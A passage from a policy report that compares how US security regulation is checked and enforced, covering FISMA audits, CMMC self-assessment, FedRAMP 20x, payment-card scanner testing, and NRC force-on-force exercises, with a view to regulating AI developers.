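| 2023 | 8 of 24 (33%) | 43 of 60 (72%) | 51 of 84 (61%) |

CIGIE's figure is higher because it includes about 60 small agencies, each of which counts as much as a department with hundreds of thousands of staff. GAO counts only large agencies and leaves out the Defense Department, whose results are classified. GAO's figure better indicates how much of the government's data is protected by well-run programmes, since the large agencies presumably hold most of it.

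Small agencies may find it easier to run a consistent programme because they have fewer bureaus to coordinate. Inspectors may also judge them more leniently. An inspector can rate a programme effective below level 4 if they justify it, and CIGIE's example is a small agency with simple systems for which a higher level would cost more than it was worth. Across the five functions, small agencies averaged about 3.2 and large ones about 3.1, a much smaller gap than the one in the table. This is consistent with leniency but doesn't prove it, because the small-agency average would also be about 3.2 if three-quarters of them were at level 4 and the rest at level 1.

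The evidence of inconsistency is clearer among the large agencies. In fiscal 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency scored 3 in all five functions, and its inspector called the programme effective. The Labor Department scored three 3s and two 4s, but its inspector called the programme ineffective. The Energy Department had one 4 and four 3s in both 2020 and 2021, but was rated effective only in the first year.

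For *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance* (2022), GAO asked inspectors general about their 2020 ratings. The Energy Department's inspector general had considered other audit work that showed no systemic problems. EPA's inspector general had decided level 3 was good enough and hadn't tested for anything higher. GAO also objected to having only two overall ratings, because "not effective" covered both the Justice Department, which needed one more score of 4 to pass, and the Office of Personnel Management, which had scores as low as 1.

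GAO asked OMB to clarify when inspectors could depart from level 4 and to create a more precise overall scale. OMB refused both, saying inspectors needed the freedom to consider each agency's mission and resources. That freedom may make ratings fairer to each agency, but it makes comparisons between agencies much less reliable.

Comparisons over time are also unreliable. Inspectors assessed 57 measures in 2021 but only 20 in 2022. In 2022, the share of large agencies with effective programmes rose by 12 percentage points, while the share of small ones fell by nine. The new selection of measures may account for part of both changes.

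### Results since 2023

More recent results for individual agencies are mixed. EPA's inspector general found that the agency reached level 4 on 30 of 37 measures in fiscal 2024 (EPA OIG, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission, a small agency, had an effective programme that year (FTC OIG, 2024). Healthcare IT News' *OIG again deems HHS' infosec program ineffective* reported that an audit around the same time found the Department of Health and Human Services' programme ineffective. The department accepted five recommendations but rejected one to finish implementing its cyber risk management strategy, which is a serious gap under a rule that depends on agencies managing their own risks.

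The Internal Revenue Service's cybersecurity program was also not effective in fiscal 2026. Auditors sampled seven systems and found that six had critical flaws that staff had not fixed within the required 30 days (O'Bannon, 2026, *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report*).

These cases are too few to show a trend, and the inspectors' position has become less secure. President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, and his administration put a hold on their council's funding in 2025, according to GovExec's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026). An inspector who fears dismissal may be less willing to use discretion against the agency.

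### Scores that agencies report themselves

OMB scores the large civilian agencies out of 100, using data from their chief information officers. In fiscal 2023 the average was 87 and no agency scored below 70, although inspectors found only a third of the large agencies' programmes effective. OMB gives points mostly for adopting particular safeguards and practices, while inspectors judge how well the agency manages them.

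OMB's counting method can also hide large gaps. One agency gave GAO the example of an organisation with ten systems. Nine are single servers that encrypt their stored data. The tenth has 100,000 devices holding sensitive data and encrypts none of it. The organisation can report that 90% of its systems use encryption, although fewer than one in 10,000 of its devices does.

Half of the chief information officers' offices at the 24 largest agencies told GAO that the measures did not always give an accurate picture of their programmes. Of the 23 inspectors who answered, ten agreed. Many of the measures had no target, so agencies had to guess what a good result was. GAO recommended that OMB link the measures to goals and take better account of risk and agency size. OMB said in January 2025 that it was working on this, but GAO still listed the recommendations as open the next month.

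CISA's hands-on assessments of high-value systems showed less improvement than OMB's scores. In fiscal 2023, CISA made 349 findings in 37 assessments, or 9.4 per assessment. That was about the same rate as the year before, while OMB's average score rose by 6%. Poor patching was again the most common problem. Weaknesses that let attackers get past the login, such as weak or reused passwords, had been a regular finding since 2017.

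### Why incident counts say little about security

Agencies reported 32,211 security incidents in fiscal 2023, up 9.9% from 29,319 the year before. OMB had first published a figure of 30,659 for fiscal 2022 and later corrected it. The increase is 5% when measured against the original figure.

Agencies said reported incidents rose mainly because of better detection, more automation and training, and changes in how they tracked incidents. Better detection alone could explain the whole increase. If 40,000 incidents actually happened in each year, agencies would have reported about 29,300 by catching 73% of them and 32,200 by catching 81%.

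The total also mixes very different events. The largest category, at 38%, was "improper usage", in which authorised users break their agency's own rules. Lost and stolen equipment accounted for 3,135 incidents. About 99% of incidents were in the two lowest priority levels, which cover events highly unlikely to affect public safety, national security or the economy.

Reported phishing roughly doubled, from 3,011 incidents to 6,198. But incidents with an unknown or "other" cause fell from 11,144 to 5,687, so some of the growth may come from better labelling.

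Serious incidents are harder to overlook or relabel, so an increase in them is somewhat better evidence of a bad year. Medium-priority incidents rose from one to 31, and incidents that agencies classed as major rose from three to 11. But these numbers are small, and one widely exploited flaw can cause several major incidents. OMB warned that the priority data could not show whether overall risk had gone up or down.

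### The case for discretion

Supporters of the risk-based approach can point to differences among agencies. A NASA official told GAO that the agency can't always comply fully with standard measures because its systems use a different operating system from most of the government's. Rigid measures can also waste effort. A Social Security Administration official complained that one employee who hadn't finished security training could make the agency non-compliant, which forced it to spend resources on that problem instead of on larger risks.

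This is a good argument for discretion over unusual systems, but many of the recurring weaknesses involve common safeguards. CIGIE found that secure settings and fixing flaws were among the lowest-rated areas in both 2021 and 2023. Control of administrators' accounts was also near the bottom. Agencies with very different missions all need these safeguards, so their differences are a weak reason to make the safeguards optional or allow long delays.

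How quickly a fixed list goes out of date depends more on who maintains it than on whether the rule is risk-based. Prescriptive lists can go out of date, as the old federal password rules did before OMB eventually told agencies to drop them, but the risk-based system relies on lists too. NIST took seven years to replace the fourth revision of SP 800-53 with the fifth, in 2020, and an official at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that some FISMA measures were nearly a decade old. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is far more prescriptive, and CISA can update it within a day.

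The third argument is that responsibility rests with an official who knows the agency's work. That official can weigh a security weakness against the harm of shutting down a service, and their signature shows who made the choice. In practice, responsibility was often unclear. When GAO surveyed the inspectors of the 24 largest agencies, 21 said that problems with management accountability contributed to ineffective programmes, and 12 cited unclear roles. Some mentioned high turnover among leaders, so the person who accepted a risk may have left before anything went wrong. Much of the harm can also fall on people who had no part in the decision, as in the OPM breach.

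Senior technology and security officials at 14 of the 24 agencies told GAO that FISMA had improved their programmes to a great extent, and those at the other ten said to a moderate extent. These officials run the programmes, so they have a reason to be generous, but they also criticised the process freely. Agencies would plausibly have done worse without FISMA, although there is no comparable group of federal agencies outside it to test this on.

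The record also provides only weak evidence that discretion itself caused the poor ratings. In the fiscal 2022 audits, the most common causes of weaknesses were unclear, outdated or missing agency standards, and a failure to check that staff met requirements. Managers' decisions not to fix a problem were a separate, less common cause. Nineteen of the 24 inspectors also said limited resources played a part. Many agencies were therefore struggling to carry out the process at all, rather than following it carefully and accepting too much risk.

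### Why OMB kept adding mandates

Agencies' slow adoption of multifactor authentication shows why a catalogue of controls was not enough. By 2009, SP 800-53's moderate baseline included this control for ordinary users who logged in over a network. Five years later, most accounts at the large civilian agencies still did not require it. Agencies could list the missing control as a weakness and keep operating their systems. They moved much faster once OMB set a target and a deadline for that one control.

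Officials who authorise individual systems also have a narrow view of the threat. Authorising each system separately was a poor defence against the SolarWinds attack, which came through software that many agencies used. OMB and CISA can see patterns across the government and order agencies to respond.

OMB continued to allow discretion when it added mandates. In December 2021 it encouraged inspectors to consider the practical effect of a weakness, not just whether a control was present. The next month it issued its much more specific zero trust strategy. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) still singled out that strategy when it described agencies' progress. Combining discretion with mandates makes sense if agencies choose most of their controls and OMB requires a few that nearly every agency needs.

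The added mandates have had uneven results. By the end of fiscal 2023, 76 agencies of all sizes had met the 80% target for detection software, 36 of them with CISA's help. But by September 2026, two years after the first deadline, only seven of 22 large agencies had met all of OMB's requirements for an inventory of networked equipment, such as building controls and laboratory instruments. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Ensure Agencies Secure Their Networked Devices* (2026) found that OMB had not issued updated guidance for fiscal 2026, which left agencies without a clear timetable.

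More than 75% of civilian agencies missed the deadline in a CISA directive on cloud security, according to Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*. The Homeland Security inspector general said that CISA has no power to enforce its directives, even though the law describes them as compulsory.

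## Checking compliance: attestations, outside assessors and automated tests

CISA may have no power to enforce its directives on other agencies, but an agency can refuse to buy from suppliers that ignore its security requirements, once it knows which ones comply. Inspectors general audit agencies, but most suppliers have no equivalent, so the government relies on suppliers' own statements, on private assessors the suppliers hire and, more recently, on automated evidence. Banks have the same problem checking the compliance of online shops that take card payments.

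| Supplier | What it submits | Who checks | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company (until January 2026) | A signed form about how it develops software | The agency collects the form but need not test it | It submits a plan to fix the gaps, or may lose the sale |
| Defence contractor | A score against 110 requirements | The contractor itself or, under a plan now on hold, an outside assessor | It can lose the contract, though it may get 180 days to fix some gaps |
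| Cloud service | A security plan and test results | An assessor it hires, then government reviewers | Agencies are not supposed to use it |
| Online shop | A questionnaire and a quarterly scan | A scanning company it hires | It must fix the flaws and pass a new scan to keep its account with the bank |

### A signature from the software company

In September 2022, OMB responded to the SolarWinds attack by telling agencies, in memorandum M-22-18, to get a signed statement, or attestation, from a software producer before using its products. MeriTalk reports that the White House approved a common form in March 2024, and that CISA opened an online repository for the forms later that month.

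A senior executive signed the form to confirm that the company followed certain practices, such as securing the computers on which it builds its software. The form did not show whether the finished product had flaws. An executive could also sign in good faith and be wrong. For months, SolarWinds did not know that intruders were inside the system where it built its software.

OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, wrote that the process was unproven and "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He added that it did not account for insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements that suited their needs. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own policies for checking it. They may continue to use the form.

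The law firm Crowell & Moring replied in *Software De-Simplified* (2026) that the form was one of the few security requirements that were the same for contractors at every federal agency. Some agencies may now keep the form while others write their own terms, so suppliers will have to track the rules by agency, or even by contract.

Vought was right that the form was unproven, but it had been available for less than two years, and his memorandum offers no evidence that separate agency policies will work better. The FISMA audits are a reason to doubt this, since many agencies struggled to run their own security programmes and must now also decide how to judge their suppliers'. A small agency also has little power to make a large software company answer questions specific to that agency. If the problem was that nobody checked the companies' signed forms, OMB could have kept the common form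 and audited a sample of the companies that signed it.

### Defence contractors that grade themselves

The Defense Department asks contractors for much more detail. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires companies that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information, such as technical drawings, to meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. A contractor starts with 110 points, subtracts one, three or five for most unmet requirements, and sends the department its total, which can be as low as −203.

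For years the department mostly took contractors' word for it. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) says that the department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. The department then set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme to verify compliance. After a revision in 2024 it had three levels:

- **Level 1** covers basic contract information. The company checks itself against 15 requirements every year.
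- **Level 2** covers more sensitive information and uses the 110 requirements. Some companies may assess themselves, but those with defence-related information need an accredited outside assessor every three years.
- **Level 3** covers the most critical unclassified information and adds 24 requirements aimed at advanced attackers. The department's own assessors do the checking.

At its first two levels, CMMC changed who checks compliance much more than it changed what companies had to do. The department estimated that an assessment alone would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Meeting the 110 requirements can also be expensive, but contractors had already agreed to meet them, so some of the cost they blame on CMMC may come from that earlier agreement.

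There were also few assessors. By December 2025 the programme had authorised 92 assessment firms, while the department buys from about 200,000 companies. If only a tenth of those companies needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 72 a year. PreVeil, which sells compliance products to contractors, put the total of Level 2 certificates at about 1,600 by June 2026. GAO warned that the department had not worked out what to do if there were too few assessors. Officials could issue waivers, but frequent waivers would defeat the programme's purpose.

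The first phase, which relied mainly on self-assessment, began in November 2025. Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement a year later. *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD's Suspension of CMMC Phase 2* (Robinson, Jefcoat and colleagues, 2026) explains that the department suspended that step on July 13, 2026 and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), a second memo told contracting officers to remove the requirements for outside and government certification from new and existing contracts. The 110 requirements still apply. Contractors continue to assess themselves, and the government will also do some assessments.

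Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that CMMC's costs and paperwork were driving small businesses away from defence work, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. This is unsurprising because the respondents were contractors who would otherwise have to pay for the assessments.

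The programme's defenders also have a stake in it. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026). The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, calls the private-sector approach the opposite of bureaucracy, though it supports cutting duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations.

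Davies also criticised CMMC for concentrating on a company's security at a single point in time. This is fair, because a company could pass in January, let its defences decline by March and keep its certificate for three years, with only its own annual statement in between. But self-assessment has the same weakness, and the person giving the score also works for the company. The pause saves money but doesn't make the checks more continuous.

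Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address CMMC's long-standing problems. The DoD CIO website describes CMMC as paused in its first phase.

### One review for many agencies

The government has used outside assessors for cloud services since 2011, through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the usual route:

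1. The provider finds an agency willing to sponsor it.
2. It writes a security plan that describes how it meets each required control.
3. It hires an accredited assessor, who tests the service and reports the results.
4. The sponsoring agency decides whether to authorise the service, much as it would one of its own systems.
5. FedRAMP's staff review the assessment and list the service as authorised.

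Other agencies can then rely on the same work. By April 2023 there were 300 authorised services, and the 24 largest agencies had used those authorisations 1,478 times, or about five times per service. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent an average of $380,000 on each service it sponsored. At that price, five agencies each doing a full review would spend $1.9 million in total. The same reasoning supports a common software form, because separate agency policies make suppliers and agencies repeat work.

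A single review can still be slow and expensive. Eight providers estimated that authorisation had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million each. These estimates are hard to compare because one provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's $3 million included its own staff, contractors and system changes. Providers also had trouble finding sponsors and said assessors were inconsistent. Both providers and agencies complained about waiting for replies.

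Agencies are supposed to use only authorised services, but nine told OMB that they were using unauthorised ones. OMB had not monitored compliance closely enough to stop them, although GAO had recommended in 2019 that it do so.

FedRAMP has since become much faster. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports that FedRAMP authorised 49 services in fiscal 2024, and GSA (2025) announced that the programme had authorised 114 by July of fiscal 2025. FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had also cleared the backlog on the older route and cut the final review to less than 30 days. Nearly all of the newly authorised services still used the long written plans, so some of the earlier delay must have come from how the government handled the reviews rather than from the paperwork.

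### Replacing descriptions with automated evidence

FedRAMP launched a new route called 20x in 2025. It replaces hundreds of written descriptions with "key security indicators", which providers support with automated evidence as far as they can. Amazon Web Services counts 63 indicators in 12 groups in its *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators*.

Suppose a provider has to show that its staff use phishing-resistant logins. Under the older route, it would write an explanation of its login policy, and an assessor would check a sample of accounts. Under 20x, the provider could write a program that queries the login system for every account without such a login, and run it every day. An outside assessor checks that the program tests what the provider says it does. If an administrator creates an exception, the provider can find it within a day instead of at the next annual assessment.

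The first pilot covered services for which a breach would do limited harm, and providers did not need a sponsoring agency. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says the programme received 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025. That was more than the board that ran FedRAMP's other older route had processed in its last four years, according to FedRAMP (2025). But automation produced the evidence faster than staff could review it, and they finished reviewing only 13 submissions during the pilot because they had not expected so many.

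A second pilot tested the method at a higher security level and drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP reported that the first services, from a group limited to three, received authorisation on March 6, 2026, and that six more providers had followed by April 27. It concluded that the indicators adapt easily to higher security levels. These early figures come from providers that volunteered or qualified for a pilot, and they measure how quickly services were authorised, not how well those services resist attack.

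Michael Rigas, then GSA's acting director, called 20x a shift from "process-driven compliance to outcome-focused security". The outcome in the login example is that every account uses the right kind of login. Checking this confirms that the provider has installed a control, but doesn't measure whether the control keeps attackers out. 20x is therefore mainly a better way to check prescriptive requirements, and a substantial improvement on reading written descriptions of them. Like the zero trust and logging mandates, it also depends on a complete inventory.

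### Scanners that certify flawed shops

An automated check is useful only if it finds problems and someone acts on them. The payment card industry has relied on such checks for years. Its security standard requires online shops to fill in a questionnaire about their own practices and pass a quarterly remote scan. Only larger merchants need an auditor to visit.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanners by building a fake online shop with 35 planted flaws, including an expired security certificate and a database that anyone on the internet could reach without a password. A remote scan could detect 29 of the flaws, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could pass. The other six concerned stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers, which a scanner can't detect from outside.

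The researchers then bought scans or used free trials from six companies, four of them approved by the industry's standards council. After each scan, they fixed only what the company demanded and repeated the scan until the shop passed. All six companies certified the shop even though it still had serious flaws.

| Scanner | Flaws found at first, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|
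| Approved, strictest | 21 | 7 |
| Approved | 16 | 15 |
| Two approved companies sharing one system | 17 | 18 |
| Not approved | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved | 7 | 25 |

Some flaws survived because the scanners missed them. None of the six detected that the shop sent login details over an unencrypted connection. In other cases, the scanner found the flaw and passed the shop anyway. All six detected that the database was open to the internet. The rules required a fix, but only two insisted on one. Paying more did not guarantee a stricter check. The two companies that shared a system charged $2,995 and $495 a year and left the same 18 flaws in place.

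The study doesn't establish why scanners were so lenient. One possible reason is that a shop chooses and pays its scanner, and can switch to another if the shop fails. New Zealand's builders had a similar choice between councils and private certifiers. Defence contractors and cloud providers also hire their own assessors, though the government has more control over those assessors. Under CMMC, for example, a firm must pass a Defense Department assessment before it can assess contractors.

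Rahaman and colleagues also ran a simpler scan on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have stopped them from passing. They assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require it, but couldn't confirm this. The most common flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was failing to check code loaded from other websites, which an attacker would need to do further work to exploit. Fewer sites, 14%, sent sensitive information without encryption, which is a more direct danger.

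Six scanners are a small sample of an industry with 97 approved companies, and the tests date from 2019. Even so, the method is useful to any regulator that relies on private assessors. The standards council tests scanning companies before it approves them, but the companies know about that test in advance. The researchers posed as ordinary customers and got much less reassuring results. A regulator could do the same by planting known flaws and counting how many an assessor finds, as US nuclear regulators stage mock attacks on power plants to test the guards.

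### Penalties for a false statement

Self-assessments are more credible when companies face large penalties for lying. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An employee or other insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

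A defence contractor's signed score is a statement to the government, so it can support such a case. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* argues that accurate scores matter more because outside assessments are paused, and Robinson and colleagues warn contractors that they still risk liability under the act.

A settlement the US Justice Department announced in March 2025 shows how far a company's own score can be from an outsider's. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, gave itself 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case, which began with a whistleblower. Later in 2025 a Georgia Tech research affiliate paid $875,000 to settle allegations that included a score of 98 for a "fictitious"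 computing environment. Two settlements can't show how many contractors inflate their scores.

The act is a useful backstop, but investigators usually need someone inside the company to come forward, and a case can take years. It also punishes false statements rather than weak security, so a contractor that honestly reports a score of −142 has not violated it, although the contractor may be in breach of its contract and lose the work.

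A specific requirement makes it much easier to prove that a company's statement of compliance is false. If a company says that every administrator uses a hardware key, a list of accounts can disprove it. If it says that its security is "reasonable" or suits its risks, the government has to prove that the company knew otherwise, and competent experts may disagree about whether the statement was false.

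## Industry rules that changed form: pipelines, chemicals, electricity and nuclear plants

Pipelines, chemicals, electricity and nuclear power are closer precedents than federal contracting for a law that would bind AI developers whether or not they sell to the government. A defence contractor can avoid the government's security rules by giving up government work, but a nuclear plant has to follow its regulator's rules for as long as it operates. Pipeline operators and electricity companies are in a similar position, as high-risk chemical sites were until 2023.

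### Pipelines: from deadlines to approved plans

In 2022 TSA replaced its fixed patching deadlines for pipelines with looser rules that it called performance-based. Operators must now carry out a TSA-approved security plan, keep an incident response plan, and set up a programme to assess their own defences, according to CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners*. A later update requires them to test at least two objectives of the incident response plan each year, according to SecurityWeek.

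The new patching rule is much looser. Dragos (2025), an industrial security company, summarises it as requiring operators to install patches in line with their own "documented risk-based methodology". If an approved methodology allows 45 days for a critical patch, an operator that takes 40 complies, although it would have missed the old 15-day deadline. This answers Healey's objection to deadlines set by outsiders. But TSA now has to judge whether 45 days is reasonable for that pipeline, which is much harder than comparing dates.

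TSA has kept these rules in force by renewing its directives. DHS (2025) ratified a one-year renewal, for example. In November 2024, TSA proposed permanent requirements in *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*. Higher-risk pipeline and rail companies would have to run a cyber risk management programme. This is a management-based rule, although TSA (2024) again called its approach performance-based. TSA does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2026 it was still requiring critical pipeline companies to submit plans for approval, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026).

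### Chemical plants: outcome standards with old guidance

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) set 18 outcome standards for sites with high-risk chemicals. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of such a site. Each site wrote a security plan, and government inspectors checked and approved it. The plans could differ because a fertiliser warehouse and a chlorine plant, for example, may need different barriers and computer controls.

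The standards came with more specific guidance. Healey quotes cyber guidance that called for means rather than outcomes, including an inventory of critical computer systems and a team able to respond to incidents at any hour. An inspector can confirm that a site has an inventory much more easily than they can confirm that it could resist sabotage, so the guidance probably influenced inspections more than the broad standards did.

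The guidance also went out of date. GAO found in 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated it in more than a decade. Some companies no longer found it relevant, according to Mitch and colleagues. Outcome standards are supposed to last longer than prescriptive ones because they don't name a technology, but that advantage is small if companies and inspectors rely on old guidance to interpret the standards.

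The legal authority for CFATS expired in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce the programme. Sites may keep their safeguards voluntarily.

### Electricity: standards written by the industry

In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. The government recommended voluntary reliability standards, which led to the creation of an industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Because NERC couldn't compel companies to follow its standards, some did not fully comply. This put other companies at risk too, since utilities share power and a failure at one can spread.

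NERC's campaign for legal powers succeeded after the 2003 blackout, the largest in the grid's history. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made NERC's standards mandatory and allowed the organisation to penalise companies that broke them. The industry still drafts the standards, but a federal regulator approves them. They now include a set on protecting the grid from cyber and physical attacks.

GAO found in 2019 that the cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices in NIST's framework. Utilities may still have been secure, because a company can do more than the standards require. But the gap is concerning because the companies that would pay for a safeguard help decide whether to require it. Mitch and colleagues suggest that industry bodies may write weaker standards, while government agencies may be slower to update theirs. The electricity and chemical cases fit that pattern, but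 two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

A comparison of seven regimes could not determine which produced the best security, because little information about companies' security performance is public. Nuclear power is a partial exception, since its regulator publishes how often a plant's guards fail to stop a mock attack.

### Nuclear plants: a standard defined by the attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every US nuclear power plant to be able to defend itself against attackers with specified characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* calls this description the *design basis threat*. Power plants must be able to stop attackers from causing damage that could release radiation. Two fuel plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also be able to stop attackers from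 stealing material such as highly enriched uranium.

The description also limits what a plant must do. According to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026), NRC has never required defences against attacks by aircraft or drones. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pushed for stricter security. He adds that NRC increased the assumed size of the attacking force after the September 11 attacks. A regulator can tighten this kind of standard by describing a stronger attacker, without choosing new safeguards for each plant.

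To test a plant, NRC also has to define a successful attack, which it does with *target sets*. A target set is a minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. If either of two pumps can cool the core, for example, the two form a target set, and attackers must disable both to succeed. The guards therefore have to protect at least one item in every target set.

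NRC tests this with *force-on-force* exercises, which Lyman compares to a sophisticated version of laser tag. As NRC ran them in 2025, they worked like this:

1. Inspectors walk around the site, study the guards' positions and rehearse possible attacks on a model of the plant.
2. They write attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command.
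3. A mock attacking force tries to reach and "destroy" a complete target set. Electronic equipment simulates the weapons. One group of guards takes part while another continues to protect the real plant.
4. NRC rates the defence. It is "effective" if the guards carry out their strategy successfully, "marginal" if they save the target set but lose part of it, and "ineffective" if the strategy fails. NRC can also rule that problems with the exercise made the result impossible to judge.
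5. The plant corrects any serious weakness and, where necessary, adds temporary protection until it has done so.

### What the exercises found

NRC has held force-on-force inspections since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. Mock attackers succeeded at 27 of the 57, or 47%, even though the plants had strengthened their security before the tests. Lyman says the industry then pressed NRC to end the programme, and NRC did so that summer. NRC restored it after staff took their objections to the press.

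The nuclear industry proposed running force-on-force exercises itself while NRC watched. NRC was preparing to agree when the September 11 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. The 2005 act that gave NERC its powers also required NRC to conduct the exercises at least once every three years.

Plants now do much better. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. From 2018 to 2025 it rated eight ineffective, and no more than two in any year. Lyman estimates that 5% to 10% of plants fail each year, which is close to the 2025 result but too high for 2020 and 2024, when the NRC rated none ineffective.

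The improvement since the 1990s is good evidence that plants got better at stopping the attacks that the NRC stages, especially because the assumed attacking force grew. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the old figure counts plants, the new one counts exercises, and the scenarios have changed.

A good result is weaker evidence about any one plant. If attackers would succeed one time in five, the plant would pass two independent exercises 64% of the time (0.8²). NRC also can't easily surprise a plant, because the plant has to provide a second group of guards, so the results may show how well guards perform when they expect an attack. Simulated weapons and pauses in the exercise can also distort the results.

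A plant that fails an exercise faces mild consequences. Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led to a "green" finding, the NRC's lowest grade, which means very low significance. The plant had to correct the problem, but the finding required no further regulatory action.

NRC has never relied on these exercises alone. Its hybrid security rules combine the design basis threat with what NRC (2026) calls "numerous prescriptive requirements", including details of physical barriers and the clear areas around them. These requirements let inspectors check a plant's defences in the three years between exercises.

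Computer security has its own rule and its own inspections. Of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, 41 came from 26 cybersecurity inspections and five came from force-on-force inspections. All but two of the 61 were of very low significance. NRC expects fewer cyber findings as plants gain experience with the cybersecurity inspections, which began in 2022. NRC describes the force-on-force exercises as tests against an armed assault, so their results are not evidence that a plant could stop hackers.

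### A regulator steps back

The exercises take up much of NRC's security inspection time. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts a force-on-force inspection at 393 hours. Spread over three years, that is 131 hours a year, or 46% of the 287 hours NRC allows for each plant's security inspections. At 393 hours each, the 17 inspections at power plants in 2025 would have taken about 6,700 hours, roughly a year's work for four full-time inspectors. These hours don't include the work of the mock attackers, the military advisers and the plant's extra guards.

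A 2025 executive order directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor owners. NRC staff proposed cutting security inspections to between 149 and 170 hours a year per plant. In April 2026, the commissioners approved most of the staff's plan and went further, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

| | 2025 | Current cycle, 2026–2028 | After the current cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
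| Exercises in each three-year cycle | NRC runs two | NRC runs one and inspects one that the plant runs | NRC observes one that the plant runs |
| Who writes the scenario for NRC's exercises | NRC | The plant can write it, subject to NRC approval | NRC no longer runs any |
| How NRC reports the result | Effective, marginal, ineffective or indeterminate | As weaknesses to correct | NRC is due to produce a transition plan by June 2028 |

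NRC's staff argued that the ratings had created a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that plants might learn more if they focused on fixing weaknesses. In its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, NRC says it can keep the same basic goals with about half the resources. The industry supported removing the ratings and giving plants a role in writing scenarios.

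Lyman calls the move to plant-run exercises "legally dubious". Under the 2005 law, NRC "shall conduct" the evaluations and must limit conflicts of interest that could influence the results. It is a legal question whether watching a plant's own exercise satisfies that duty, but the conflict of interest is clear because the plant would help design a test of its own guards. NRC's staff had not offered the commissioners this option. They warned that even under their own, more limited proposal, the quality of scenarios could vary and people might doubt NRC's independence.

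Without the ratings, NRC's yearly report to Congress will no longer give formal results, so the public won't be able to see whether plants are failing more often. NRC could keep the focus on learning and still publish whether the attackers reached their target.

Another change could make the exercises easier. The NRC's staff plan to evaluate an industry-developed scoring method that would limit how many of the attackers' listed abilities an exercise can combine. They say this would keep scenarios challenging but reasonable for a private guard force. But a plant must be able to defend against the whole design basis threat, and a successful defence against a limited version would not show that it can.

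In June 2026 NRC also proposed removing many of the prescriptive requirements. The change is part of a wider security rule that NRC expects to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The security goal would change from preventing serious core damage and sabotage of spent fuel to preventing a radiation release above set limits. NRC says this would suit reactors without conventional cores, and that existing plants could comply by continuing to prevent core damage. Lyman objects that an attack could cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without counting as sabotage under the new definition.

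The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order. If the NRC adopts the proposal, the agency will rely more on measuring outcomes while letting the plants run the main test themselves. Dropping prescriptive requirements is easier to justify when the regulator runs strong, independent tests.

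### Who can run an outcome standard

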